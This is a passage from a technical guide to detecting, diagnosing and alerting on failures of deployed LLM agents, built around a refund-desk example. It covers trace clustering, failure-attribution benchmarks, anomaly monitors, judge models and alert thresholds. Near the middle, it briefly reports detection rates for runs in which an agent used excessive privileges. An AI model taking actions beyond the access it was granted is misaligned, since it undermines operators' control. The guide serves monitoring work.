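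Taxi can also define clusters by text patterns, because much of what agents and tools write is formulaic. It keeps the full text of each step, which people can also search. In the refund traces, a search for "no order found" would find every failed lookup, whether the run ended in a timeout, a refusal or a wrong payment.

Dar reports five cases from production, three of which involved broken tools or missing access:

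- **The broken search pattern.** One cluster contained searches that had returned nothing. The patterns were valid, but a tool further down the line silently treated them as non-matches. The agent tried other approaches and often finished its task, so no single run looked faulty.
- **The missing dependency.** In another cluster, the agent repeatedly tried to use a program that nobody had installed in its environment, and then abandoned that line of work.
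- **The expired credential.** A third cluster held almost identical authentication failures involving one external service. Someone had revoked an access token, and what had looked like scattered problems in many runs was a single incident.

These cases suit the method because each fault left nearly the same words in every affected trace. The discount error would be harder to find. A payment call for €80 looks almost the same whether the shop owed €80 or €64, so the faulty steps would probably share a cluster with sound ones. Embeddings can also pick up the wrong kind of similarity. When Dar applied Taxi to 87,140 steps by agents that review security warnings in code, text patterns sorted the steps by what the agent was doing, but embeddings sorted them by what the code was about. For the refund desk, embeddings might separate steps about lamps from steps about shoes.

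Taxi's report is a company's account of its own product, and Dar calls the cases anecdotal. The report omits how many clusters pointed to no fault and how many repeated errors the method missed, so the cases show that the method can find such errors but not how reliably.

### Cost, coverage and stability

| | Self-Harness | ProbeAgent | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it groups | Failed runs | Diagnosed errors, sometimes several per run | Single steps |
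| Main cost | A diagnosis of every failed run | A diagnosis of every failed run, plus comparisons and new tests | One embedding per step; a model only names the clusters |
| Coverage | Failures that a test detects | Failures that a test detects | All steps with embeddings; patterns cover only matching text |
| Stability | Identical signatures always give identical groups | Groups change with the settings and the data | Clusters stay fixed until someone publishes a new version |

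A team that compares one month with the next needs a stable way of grouping failures. Raising ProbeAgent's μ from 0.02 to 0.05 increased the number of groups from 565 to 659 for the same 1,244 failures, so the number of distinct errors can rise just because a setting changed. Taxi avoids this by assigning new steps to existing clusters, but it may put a new kind of behaviour, such as the agent's first gift card refunds, in whichever old cluster is nearest. A team can combine the approaches by clustering all steps cheaply and then paying to diagnose only runs from the clusters that look suspicious.

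Any method can also find a group of failures whose shared cause is a wrong expected outcome. In Dar's security test, four agents reviewed the same 2,737 warnings. All four were marked wrong on 574 of them, compared with about 120 if their mistakes had been independent. Almost half of the 574 came from one code repository, where the code the agents called vulnerable does look exploitable. Dar suspects that some of the labels there are wrong.

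### Fixed lists and discovered classes

All three methods derive their groups from the data, but failures can also be sorted into a fixed list of classes. The best-known list is MAST (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which is for systems in which several agents work together. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that MAST draws 14 failure modes from more than 1,600 traces and shows that poor coordination and system design do as much harm as the errors of individual models.

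A fixed list of error classes lets a team compare months, products or models, and it works from the first failure. But its classes can be too broad to suggest a repair. Huang and colleagues compared ProbeAgent's groups with a list of eight classes on the same 961 failures. The class "incomplete" contained 264 failures, which ProbeAgent had spread across 163 groups. For example, it separated agents that planned an action without taking it from agents that stopped before saving a file. ProbeAgent's groups were at the other extreme, with a median size of one failure. A team can assign each cause to one broad class, then report by class and repair by cause. Wu instead sorted failures into five classes by how they had escaped notice, which shows where checks are missing.

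A published list may also omit a system's most common failures or include classes that don't apply to it. The refund agent works alone, so any class about coordination between agents would stay empty. Jarmak recommends reading about a hundred local traces before choosing classes, though she notes that no one has measured whether a hundred is the right number. Her own first list omitted failures that turned out to be the most common in her traces. Dar mentions a newer method from MAST's developers, AdaMAST, which uses language models to build a list from a system's own traces.

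### How often automated methods find the cause

Sorting failures by cause works only if the diagnoses are right. Researchers usually measure diagnostic accuracy in systems of several agents, and *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two common measures. Agent accuracy is how often a method identifies the agent responsible, and step accuracy is how often it identifies the exact step. Agent accuracy is coarser because one agent may act many times in a run.

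The Who&When benchmark, by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues (2025), contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, with causes labelled by experts. Jarmak reports that the best method Zhang's team tested identified the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5% of cases, and the step responsible in only 14.2%. Ma and colleagues (2025) later identified the correct step in 36.2% of cases on the same family of benchmarks.

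Results from 2026 depend heavily on the kind of failure. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a simple statistical model on labelled failures to rank the steps of a run by their wording, and compares it with two earlier trained methods, StepFinder and ASCon.

| Failures | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| 6,257 injected failures (Who&When Pro) | RecordRoute | 90.9% |
| 218 natural failures (TraceElephant) | RecordRoute | 27.1% |
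| Same natural failures | ASCon | 18.8% |
| Same natural failures | StepFinder | 11.0% |

Part of the gap between 90.9% and 27.1% comes from run length, which averages about 6 steps in the first set and 27 in the second. Injected errors may also be easier to recognise, as they were for Mohammadi's judge. A refund team should expect results closer to the lower figure, and it would have to label some of its own agent's failures before using this method.

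Stronger models may do better than the language models Duan and colleagues tested for comparison, which were older and open. In *CatchBench* (2026), a frontier model had the highest step accuracy, but 126 runs were too few to separate its score clearly from those of seven other judges. Benchmarks can also be easier than production. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that they supply the correct answer to each task, which operators often don't have.

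People don't always agree on the decisive step either. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators labelled 486 failed runs. Their agreement was 0.91 on customer-service runs averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 on coding runs averaging 120, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some benchmarks therefore also report how often a method comes close to the labelled step, including TraceElephant, which *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduces. A near miss still saves a reader time, but when *Who Broke the System?* (2026) tested several methods with a small model, many predictions on the harder logs were more than 30 steps off.

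With step accuracy this low, automated diagnosis is better for suggesting causes than for confirming them, and Jarmak would leave any consequential verdict to a named person. Repeated errors offer extra evidence, though, because the refund team can compare many runs, while these benchmarks test diagnosis of one failed run at a time. If every overpaid refund involves a discounted order and no correct refund does, the team has a strong lead even if no method finds the faulty step in any single trace.

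### Which error to fix first

Failure counts are a poor guide to how common each cause is if they come from runs that happened to attract attention. List-price refunds made up only two of the original ten runs, but they may be undercounted because customers who get too much money rarely complain. Once the team knows the four causes, it can search all of the week's 2,800 traces for them, for example by comparing each payment with the amount charged. Suppose it finds 210 failures.

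| Cause | Opportunities | Failures | Failures per opportunity | Harm per failure | Harm per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent refunds list price | 140 | 140 | 100% | €16 | €2,240 |
| Agent counts from order date | 40 | 10 | 25% | €80 | €800 |
| Lookup fails on hyphens | 60 | 45 | 75% | €12 | €540 |
| Payment tool hangs | 300 | 15 | 5% | €12 | €180 |

An opportunity is a run in which the error could have occurred. For the list-price error, that is a discounted order, and for the date error, a request that the two ways of counting would decide differently. Suppose a failed lookup or a hanging payment costs an average of €12 in staff time to sort out the refund by hand. The date error costs more, say €80, because a customer who is told that the 30 days have passed may give up and shop elsewhere, while one who is told that the order doesn't exist will usually write again. The date error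 is the rarest of the four but ranks second by harm. The lookup error caused half of the ten failures and ranks third.

The rate per opportunity helps to predict what happens when the mix of requests changes:

expected harm = opportunities × failures per opportunity × harm per failure

If a sale raises the share of discounted orders from 5% to 20%, the list-price error will cost 560 × 100% × €16 = €8,960 a week, although the agent is no worse than before. The error rate under a given condition also shows how well the team understands the cause. The list-price error occurs on 100% of discounted orders, so the discount fully explains it. Payments hang on only 5% of orders with the suspect card type, so the team should look for a second condition.

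Rates per step are easier to compute but harder to interpret. Dar measured how often agents repeated a call unchanged after it had failed or already given an answer. Gemini 3 Pro did this 11.0 times per 1,000 steps, compared with 2.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent whose calls fail more often has more chances to make this mistake, so the difference doesn't show which agent reacts worse to a failed call.

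When nobody can estimate the cost of an error, Chang and colleagues instead measure its severity, the percentage of runs with that local error that fail. In the refund example, 45 of the 60 runs with an empty lookup fail, a severity of 75%. In the other 15, the agent finds the order by the customer's name. If 200 runs contain a badly formed tool call but only 10 fail, the severity is 5%, because the agent usually corrects the call and continues. A high severity doesn't prove that the local error caused the failures, since difficult requests may produce both.

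The ranking also has to account for what the team can fix. Zhang and colleagues rank Self-Harness's groups by size and by how likely a change to the harness is to help, and set aside groups that reflect a hard task or the model's limits. The refund team can fix the list-price error by changing which field the agent sends to the payment tool. If the only way to fix the hanging payments is to switch payment providers, saving €180 a week may never justify the work.

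## How can unusual behaviour be detected during a run?

A search through old traces finds only the causes a team already knows, and only after the shop has paid the money. Anomaly detection software can watch a run in progress, compare each step with the steps of earlier sound runs, and raise an alarm when the difference is large. It needs no description of the error, so it can catch failures nobody predicted, but only if they look unusual.

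Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways of defining normal behaviour. Developers can write it down as rules, or software can learn it from earlier runs.

### Simple rules

The CNCF team's block on identical consecutive calls would stop the refund agent when it looks up an order number with a hyphen, finds nothing and repeats the call. The team's cost alert catches slower problems, such as a conversation that keeps growing. If recent refund runs cost €0.03 on average and the team sets the limit at five times that, the alert goes out when a run reaches €0.15.

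An agent can loop without making two identical calls in a row, for example by alternating between two searches. *Cadence* (2026) describes LivePlan, a monitor for coding agents that represents the agent's actions as a graph and looks for loops in it. LivePlan also assigns each action to a phase of the work, so it can detect when the agent skips a phase. Some repetition is legitimate, though, such as when an agent makes identical calls every few seconds to check whether a payment has cleared.

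Loop rules also do little to detect an agent that gives up too early. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested several detectors on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, without injecting any failures. In most failed runs, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a person. A score that counted identical calls and repeated tool sequences was above zero in only 27% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

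### What to measure

A monitor that learns from sound runs needs measurements it can take at every step. Dubey uses the text of the step, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and facts about the action, such as its type, delay, output length and whether it returned an error. Leaving out token uncertainty made no difference to how well his monitor ranked runs, which is useful because some providers don't supply it.

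Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, took 16 measurements from the traces of two multi-agent assistants. The numbers of steps, tools and agents were the most useful for detecting faulty runs, and delay was less useful. But the researchers had labelled a run as faulty if it called any agent or tool more than once, took a wrong path or returned an error. Counting tool calls therefore comes close to reproducing the label, and the ranking may not hold for an agent that has good reasons to call a tool twice.

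Averaging across a run's steps can also hide a single unusual step. If nine steps have an anomaly score of 0 and one has a score of 5, the average is only 0.5, while the maximum is 5. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) found that standard detectors did poorly when they received only the average of a run's step embeddings. The best reached an F1 of 0.69. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, and equals 1 only if both are perfect. Naagarajan and Streif used the maximum step score, although averaging the three highest scores worked better on some of their data.

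### Distance from normal

With one measurement, the obvious anomaly score is the number of standard deviations between a step and the average of sound steps. With several, the software also has to consider how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance does this:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of measurements for one step and μ is the list of their averages in sound runs. The covariance matrix Σ contains the variance of each measurement and the covariance of each pair. For two measurements that lie z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

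D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the refund agent's replies average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, and take an average of 4 seconds with a standard deviation of 1. Longer replies tend to take longer, with a correlation of 0.8 between length and time.

| Reply | Deviations | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 250 tokens in 5 seconds | +1 and +1 | 1.1 |
| 250 tokens in 3 seconds | +1 and −1 | 3.2 |

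Long replies rarely arrive as quickly as the second one did, although its length and response time are each unremarkable. The combination could mean that a different model is answering.

Naagarajan and Streif use a simpler distance that ignores correlations and would score both replies as 1. At each step they measure thousands of activations, the numbers inside the model just before it acts. A few dozen sound runs don't contain enough data to estimate how all of these vary together.

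#### From a score to an alarm

The permitted false-alarm rate determines the threshold. The software scores sound runs that it did not use to learn the normal pattern, takes the highest score from each, and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share of these runs exceeds it. At a limit of 5%, ten out of 200 sound runs score above the threshold, but with 20 runs only one does, so the threshold depends on a single run.

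When limited to wrongly flagging 10% of sound runs, a detector that combined three of Naagarajan and Streif's signals caught 63% of failures. If 20 of the shop's 400 daily runs were faulty, it would flag about 13 of these and 38 sound ones, so about 25% of its flags would be correct. If only 1% of runs were faulty, 6% of its flags would be correct. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the scores to decide which runs people should review first. Stopping every flagged run would interrupt one in ten sound refunds.

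### Adding up small deviations

A threshold for single steps misses a fault that makes every step slightly unusual. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from industrial quality control that adds up such deviations:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + deviation − allowance)

The sum starts at zero. Subtracting the allowance at each step prevents ordinary variation from building up, and the maximum keeps a series of low values from hiding a later rise. Suppose the order lookup normally takes 2 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. The allowance is 0.5 standard deviations and the alarm threshold is 5.

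| Step | Delay | Deviation | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 s | 0.3 | 0 + 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.90 s | 1.8 | 0 + 1.8 − 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.80 s | 1.6 | 1.3 + 1.6 − 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.05 s | 2.1 | 2.4 + 2.1 − 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2.95 s | 1.9 | 4.0 + 1.9 − 0.5 | 5.4 |

The alarm goes off at the fifth step. A rule that waits for a single deviation of 3 would have stayed silent throughout.

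The online textbook's *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends setting the CUSUM allowance to half the shift one wants to detect quickly. It compares CUSUM with a limit of three standard deviations on single values, using both to detect shifts in either direction.

| Shift in the average | CUSUM: values until alarm | Single-value limit: values until alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
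| 1 standard deviation | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.6 | 2.0 |

CUSUM detects small shifts much faster and large ones slightly more slowly, so quality engineers often use both methods, according to the chapter. These averages assume independent, normally distributed values, which an agent's steps rarely produce. The bigger problem for the refund desk is that most of its runs have fewer than ten steps, so a small shift would usually go unnoticed until the run was over.

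### What Dubey's monitor caught

Dubey's main monitor applies CUSUM to prediction errors, which are larger when a step is more surprising. A small network with fixed random connections processes the steps so far, and a layer fitted only on sound runs predicts the next step's measurements. The monitor keeps separate sums for text, token uncertainty and actions, because a single average would hide a clear change in the few uncertainty measurements among the many others. It raises an alarm if any sum passes the threshold. Collecting the measurements and scoring a step typically takes less than a millisecond.

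The table shows how many injected failures the monitor caught in nine data sets from agents using real tools. Not every data set contains every type of failure.

| Injected failure | Share caught, by data set |
|---|---|
| Loop | 48–100% |
| Cascade of tool errors | 17–100%, at least 55% in seven of nine |
| Sudden change of goal | 66–86% in four of five |
| Malformed tool result | 5–50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0–20% |

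Loops and tool errors change what an agent does, but an agent that retrieves the wrong document may carry on as usual. Dubey therefore added nine measurements of the tool results, including how well each result matches the query and whether its format is valid. In a pooled set of injected failures, the added measurements raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58%, and of other failures from 74% to 79%. They would still miss the list-price error, because €80 is a relevant and well-formed result.

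The same pattern appeared in ATBench, a collection of safe and unsafe runs from other researchers. The monitor detected 51% of runs in which the agent used excessive privileges but only 4% of those with inaccurate information. Gradual drift away from the goal was also hard to detect, because when each step differs only slightly from the last, the next one remains easy to predict and little surprise accumulates.

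The monitor's memory of earlier steps helped most when a failure had time to develop. The monitor caught 9 percentage points more failures than a detector based on Mahalanobis distance when the run lasted at most three steps after the failure began, and 40 points more when it lasted nine or more. In AFTraj-2K, another outside collection, 61% of the 771 failed runs ended within three steps. The simpler distance-based detector may be enough for short tasks like refunds.

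### A new model needs a new baseline

Researchers often measure how well a detector ranks runs by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Dubey calibrated his monitor on sound runs by the model Qwen 2.5 7B and then used it on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same kinds of tasks, tools and injected failures. The monitor's AUROC was 0.527, and it raised alarms on 75% of Llama's sound runs. Recalibrating it on Llama's sound runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. The failures were therefore detectable, but the first calibration had made Llama's ordinary behaviour look abnormal.

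When a monitor is used in a new setting, it can sometimes still rank failed runs above successful ones even though its alarm threshold no longer works well. On AFTraj-2K, Dubey's monitor had an AUROC of 0.745, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught only 4.8% of failures. A dashboard that showed only the alarms would have left out nearly all the failures.

Smaller changes to an agent may reduce a baseline's performance less. When Naagarajan and Streif made their agent's choices more random, the old baseline gave an AUROC of 0.793 and a new one gave 0.814. They still found that a baseline doesn't work for a different agent.

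Fitting Dubey's monitor takes 1.7 seconds, so most of the work in recalibrating it is collecting sound runs. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, the ranking stayed about as good with five successful runs as with 21, but five runs are too few to set a 5% threshold. A shop that switches models has no sound live runs from the new model on the first day, when new errors are especially likely. The shop could build a provisional baseline from its prepared test requests and replace that baseline once it has confirmed the outcomes of enough live runs.

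### Failures nobody injected

Dubey's monitor did much worse on failures that arose on their own. He ran an agent 30 times with a setting that makes its output more random, and it failed 11 times. The completion check caught the seven runs in which the agent silently gave up. In three others the agent invented a count, and in one it gave an answer with unsupported material. The monitor caught only one of the three invented counts. Its AUROC on these runs was between 0.31 and 0.42, so failed runs tended to score as more normal than sound ones. This may be because a run that stops early has fewer steps that could score high.

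The monitor had kept its earlier calibration, but with a new baseline from runs with the same setting, it still raised alarms on 36% of sound runs. Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate, but they give no reason to expect the monitor to detect failures in production as often as it detected injected ones.

Naagarajan and Streif had more success with natural failures, using 660 runs by Llama 3.1 8B. Only 64 of them succeeded, so this agent was far weaker than one a shop would deploy.

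| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Model's internal activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of transcript | 0.640 |
| Embedding of transcript | 0.551 |
| Judge model with 24 billion parameters | 0.433 |

The activations gave the best ranking, but an operator that calls a model through a provider's API usually can't read them. Counting steps did surprisingly well overall but less well on retail tasks, where its AUROC was 0.585. Naagarajan and Streif also looked only at failures without any tool error, which are the most like the refund desk's silent failures. On these, the activations had an AUROC of only 0.624, measured on a slightly different set of runs.

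The result for the transcript embedding depended on which model played the customer. In a smaller set of runs, the result fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when the researchers replaced GPT-4o with a local model in that role. A monitor that works on simulated customers may therefore fail on real customers, who write differently from both models.

### What a judge model adds

A monitor flags unusual patterns, while a judge model can check whether the agent is still doing what the customer asked. In one data set, Dubey's judge caught every change of goal but missed most of the corrupted content, all of which the monitor caught. In other data sets, the monitor missed most wrong documents and at least half of the malformed results, so a team that uses both can still miss corrupted content.

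Naagarajan and Streif's judge called 99% of runs failures. Ranking the runs by the probability of failure it assigned, instead of using its yes-or-no answers, did no better than chance. Success on these tasks depends on the final state of the database, which wasn't in the transcript the judge read, and both successful and failed runs can end with the agent politely transferring the customer to a person. Another judge or prompt might have done better, but the judge would still have lacked the database record.

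Calling a judge at every step is expensive, so some monitors call it at intervals. *Cadence* describes Wink, which inspects a coding agent's run after a fixed number of steps and lets the agent continue while the judge evaluates it. *Cadence* argues that a fixed interval ignores what the agent is doing. If checks came every ten steps, a five-step refund run would finish before the first check. A team could instead call the judge before consequential actions, such as a payment.

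### Detectors trained on labelled failures

Supervised detectors learn from examples of sound and faulty runs. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect whether a run is anomalous and locate its first faulty step. Each training example needs both labels, and people would take a long time to label tens of thousands of runs.

The researchers created the labels automatically. They took successful runs from an existing collection, changed one step in each, and had a language model complete the run from there. Because they chose which step to change, they knew where the error began. Some changes made the task fail, some added useless steps, and others made the agent continue after the task was finished or had become impossible. The researchers paired each of the 31,742 faulty runs with its original, which gave 63,484 examples. Reviewers checked 500 of these and agreed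 with the labelled error type in 96.2% of cases and with the labelled step in 94.5%.

Liu and colleagues set aside a tenth of the examples for testing and trained Qwen3-4B on the rest.

| Model | F1, averaged over sound and faulty runs | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without this training | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| TrajAD | 81.8% | 53.8% |

A model also had to describe the error in roughly the right words to count as finding the step. In early tests without this condition, models scored about 71.5%, often by guessing the right step without identifying the problem.

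Liu and colleagues also trained a version without examples from simulated physical tasks, then tested it on such tasks. It detected faulty runs almost as well as a version trained on all domains (F1 of 83.1% versus 83.8%), but found the exact step in only 38% of cases, compared with 53%. Detection seems to carry over to new kinds of task better than locating the error does.

Half of the test runs were faulty. If the reported precision and recall apply to faulty runs, they imply a false-alarm rate of about 17%. At that rate, only about one flag in five would be correct if 5% of runs were faulty. Unlike the originals, the faulty runs also contain text by the model that completed them. A detector could score well partly by recognising that model's style, and none of these tests rules this out.

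Pathak and colleagues tested both approaches on the same traces. They trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on sound and faulty runs. They trained SVDD only on sound runs, and it learned a boundary around them.

| Assistant | XGBoost | SVDD |
|---|---|---|
| Stock market analysis | 98.0% | 96.5% |
| Research and writing | 94.8% | 89.6% |

The figures are the share of runs each method classified correctly. Labelled failures improved accuracy by only 2 to 5 percentage points, which may not justify the work of labelling them. SVDD needs some labels too, because someone has to confirm which runs are sound. Pathak and colleagues also used labelled failures to tune its settings. SVDD missed all 14 faulty runs that XGBoost missed. These runs tended to take a short, wrong path without loops or errors, so their measurements looked normal.

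Even a detector that learns only from sound runs may need examples of failures to set its threshold. Advani trained Trajectory Guard on 5,752 sound runs but chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on runs with synthetic errors. Its F1 was 0.92 on other synthetic errors. It also flagged 86% of runs in a set of security failures and 92% in a set of failures by multi-agent systems, but neither set contained sound runs, so these figures don't measure its false alarm rate. Its F1 was 0.96 on runs of two to five steps and 0.87 on runs of more than ten.

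### When the baseline gets old

Normal behaviour can change even if the model stays the same. The shop may add a fraud check, or customers may start sending photographs. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, warns in *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* that a baseline fixed at deployment will eventually flag every day as unusual. It recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for the first baseline, then updating it on a rolling basis, weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones.

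Suppose the lengths of sound refund runs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 8 steps and a standard deviation of 2. The monitor flags the longest 5%, or runs above about 11.3 steps. The new fraud check adds four steps to every run, so a monitor still using the frozen baseline flags about 64% of sound runs.

A rolling baseline adapts to the fraud check within weeks, but it can also adapt to a fault. Suppose the agent becomes less efficient and its average run grows by 0.2 steps each week. After 30 weeks, the average run takes 14 steps instead of 8. A baseline from the previous four weeks is only half a step below the current average, so the monitor flags about 8% of runs throughout, slightly more than the intended 5%. Compared with the original baseline, the average would be three standard deviations higher.

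The refund team can keep both baselines. The rolling baseline would detect sudden changes in single runs, and a monthly comparison with the original would show slow changes. Before the team replaces the original, it should be able to explain the difference, for example by the date of the fraud check. If it can't, it should read some recent runs first.

Faulty runs can also get into an updated baseline. Naagarajan and Streif added failed runs to their set of successful ones until the failed runs made up 30% of the set. The AUROC for detection using activations hardly changed, because most steps in a failed run are normal, but the AUROC using the transcript embedding fell from 0.857 to 0.753. The refund desk can't easily keep failed runs out of a weekly baseline, because customers have 60 days to dispute a refund. Runs with known outcomes would be about two months old, so the team has to choose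 between recent runs and confirmed ones, or have people check a sample of recent runs before using them.

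## When should a rise in errors raise an alert?

Like a monitor for single runs, an alert rule for many runs needs a baseline and a threshold. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 1% of requests, or about four a day. The team knows the cause and has postponed the repair, but wants to be alerted if the number rises. Ordinary code can identify and count these refusals. But the count varies from day to day even when nothing has changed, so seven wrongful refusals in a day could be due to a real change or to chance.

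### A threshold on the daily count

If failures occur independently at a constant average of λ a day, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k failures in one day:

P(k) = λᵏ × exp(−λ) / k!

With λ = 4, the probability of ten or more failures in a day is 0.8%, so an alert set at ten would go off by chance about once every 123 days.

| Alert at | False alarm, per day | Detects a rise to 6 on the first day | Detects a rise to 12 on the first day |
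|---|---|---|---|
| 8 failures | 5.1% | 26% | 91% |
| 10 failures | 0.8% | 8% | 76% |
| 12 failures | 0.1% | 2% | 54% |

An alert at ten is a good choice if the team mainly fears a sudden tripling of errors. It takes 12 days on average to detect a 50% rise, so it is a poor choice for catching increases of that size.

A false-alarm rate that is low for one rule can become a problem when the team adds rules for other counts, such as empty replies, repeated tool calls and transfers to a person. Fifty such rules, each on a count that averages four a day, would produce 50 × 0.8% × 7 ≈ 3 false alarms a week. If something really goes wrong once a month, about 12 of every 13 alerts will be false.

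A fixed threshold also works only if traffic is steady. If a sale brings 1,200 requests in a day instead of 400, the agent will wrongly refuse about 12 of them at its usual 1% rate, and the alert will have a 76% chance of going off, the same as if the error rate had tripled on a normal day. The team should therefore compute the threshold from each day's number of requests. Failures that come in clusters, for example because one customer sends the same request five times, cause more false alarms than the formula predicts.

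### Detecting a small rise

CUSUM, the running sum that Dubey's monitor applies to single steps, also works on daily counts, with the day's number of failures in place of the deviation. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the standard allowance for detecting a rise from λ₀ to λ₁:

allowance = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁ / λ₀)

For a rise from 4 to 6 errors a day, the amount subtracted from each day's count is 2 / 0.405 = 4.93. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 7, 5, 8, 6 and 7 requests on five successive days. The running sum is then 2.07, 2.14, 5.21, 6.28 and 8.35. With a limit of 8, the alarm goes off on the fifth day, although no single day's count reached ten.

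The team sets the limit based on how often it can tolerate a false alarm. The table compares four rules by the average number of days until an alert. For simplicity, the CUSUM rules use an allowance of 5 and raise an alert when the sum reaches the limit.

| Rule | No change (false alarm) | Rise to 6 a day | Rise to 12 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 failures in a day | 123 | 12 | 1.3 |
| CUSUM, limit 8 | 172 | 8 | 1.7 |
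| 11 failures in a day | 352 | 23 | 1.5 |
| CUSUM, limit 10 | about 420 | 10 | 2.0 |

If the team wants no more than one false alarm a week from all fifty rules, each rule may go off by chance only once in 350 days. The last two rows meet this condition, and of these, CUSUM detects the small rise in less than half the time the other takes.

Teams rarely need to calculate such limits by hand. Knoth's *pois.cusum.crit* documents a function that finds the smallest limit for a chosen average time between false alarms. If the counts don't follow a Poisson distribution, the team can simulate many periods without a fault and set the limit from their highest sums, just as a monitor's threshold is set from the highest scores of sound runs. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* describes this method for hospitals. How many false alarms are acceptable depends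 on who has to respond. *Mobile Phone–based Infectious Disease Surveillance System, Sri Lanka* describes a system that tracks animal diseases through reports from vets and was set to allow one false alarm every 52 weeks.

#### An uncertain baseline

All these figures assume that the team knows the true average. If it has counted 56 failures in two weeks, its estimate is 4 a day, but the true average could plausibly be as high as 5 (the upper 95% confidence limit). At that rate, an alert set at 10 would go off by chance on 3.2% of days, four times as often as planned.

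Heidema and colleagues tested a correction for this on reports of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, among travellers returning from 86 countries. They estimated each country's normal rate from three years of data, then monitored the next seven years. Ordinary CUSUM limits produced 26 alarms, 12 of them false. Setting the limits as if each normal rate were at the top of its confidence interval cut false alarms from 12 to one, but also cut true alarms from 14 to nine. The researchers counted an alarm as false if they found no published report of an outbreak, so some of those alarms may have coincided with real outbreaks.

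The refund team faces the same choice while its baseline is short. It can use the cautious limits for an error that costs €12 to correct, but if an error costs €80 each time, finding it late may cost more than extra false alarms.

### Error budgets and burn rates

Web services often use a different kind of rule, which Google's *Alerting on SLOs* explains in detail. SLO stands for service level objective, such as a target that 99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the share of requests that may fail. The burn rate is how fast a service uses up this budget:

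burn rate = current error rate / permitted error rate

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. At a burn rate of 10, it lasts three. To find the burn rate at which to raise an alert, the team decides how much of the budget it is willing to lose before it responds:

threshold = share of budget × length of the SLO period / length of the window

Google suggests alerting someone immediately if a service uses 2% of its 30-day error budget in one hour. Since 30 days have 720 hours, this is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 / 1 = 14.4. Google also suggests an immediate alert if the service uses 5% in six hours, a burn rate of 6. If it uses 10% in three days, a burn rate of 1, Google recommends a ticket that someone handles during working hours.

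Each rule also checks a shorter window, which is one twelfth as long in the two urgent rules. The one-hour alert requires a burn rate above 14.4 in both the last hour and the last five minutes. Without the five-minute condition, the alert could continue for almost an hour after the problem had ended. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* lists the same windows and thresholds for a 99.9% target, so operators may find these numbers as settings in a commercial product.

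#### Why 14.4 does not suit an agent

Agents usually have much lower success targets than web services. Suppose the shop wants 90% of refund runs to be correct. The permitted error rate is 10%, so even if every run fails, the burn rate is 100% / 10% = 10. An alert set at a burn rate of 14.4 could never fire, because 144% of runs would have to fail.

| Success target | Highest possible burn rate | Error rate needed to reach 14.4 |
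|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1.44% |
| 99% | 100 | 14.4% |
| 95% | 20 | 72% |
| 90% | 10 | Impossible |

Google acknowledges this problem and advises services with very low targets to adjust the parameters. If a team with such a target copies the defaults, its alert will never go off, and the team could mistake this for a sign that the agent works well.

The time windows are also too short for the refund agent. It gets about 17 requests an hour, or between one and two every five minutes, so its five-minute error rate is usually 0%, 50% or 100%. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows a monitor at Microsoft that reports an incident when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. With 17 requests an hour, a single failure would trigger that alert, because it makes the error rate 6%.

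The six-hour rule can still work. At a 90% target, it raises an alert when more than 60 of about 100 requests fail. But if the agent breaks down completely, the alert takes over three and a half hours. An alert after five failed runs in a row would catch a complete breakdown within about 18 minutes. If 5% of runs normally fail, independently of one another, five in a row will fail by chance about once in 23 years. This rule requires a check that grades each run immediately.

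Google also suggests adding artificial requests when real traffic is low. The refund team could send a test request for a discounted order every hour and compare the refund with the known correct amount. It should count these tests separately, because Google warns that successful artificial requests can hide failures that affect real users. Artificial requests also cover only the situations that someone prepared.

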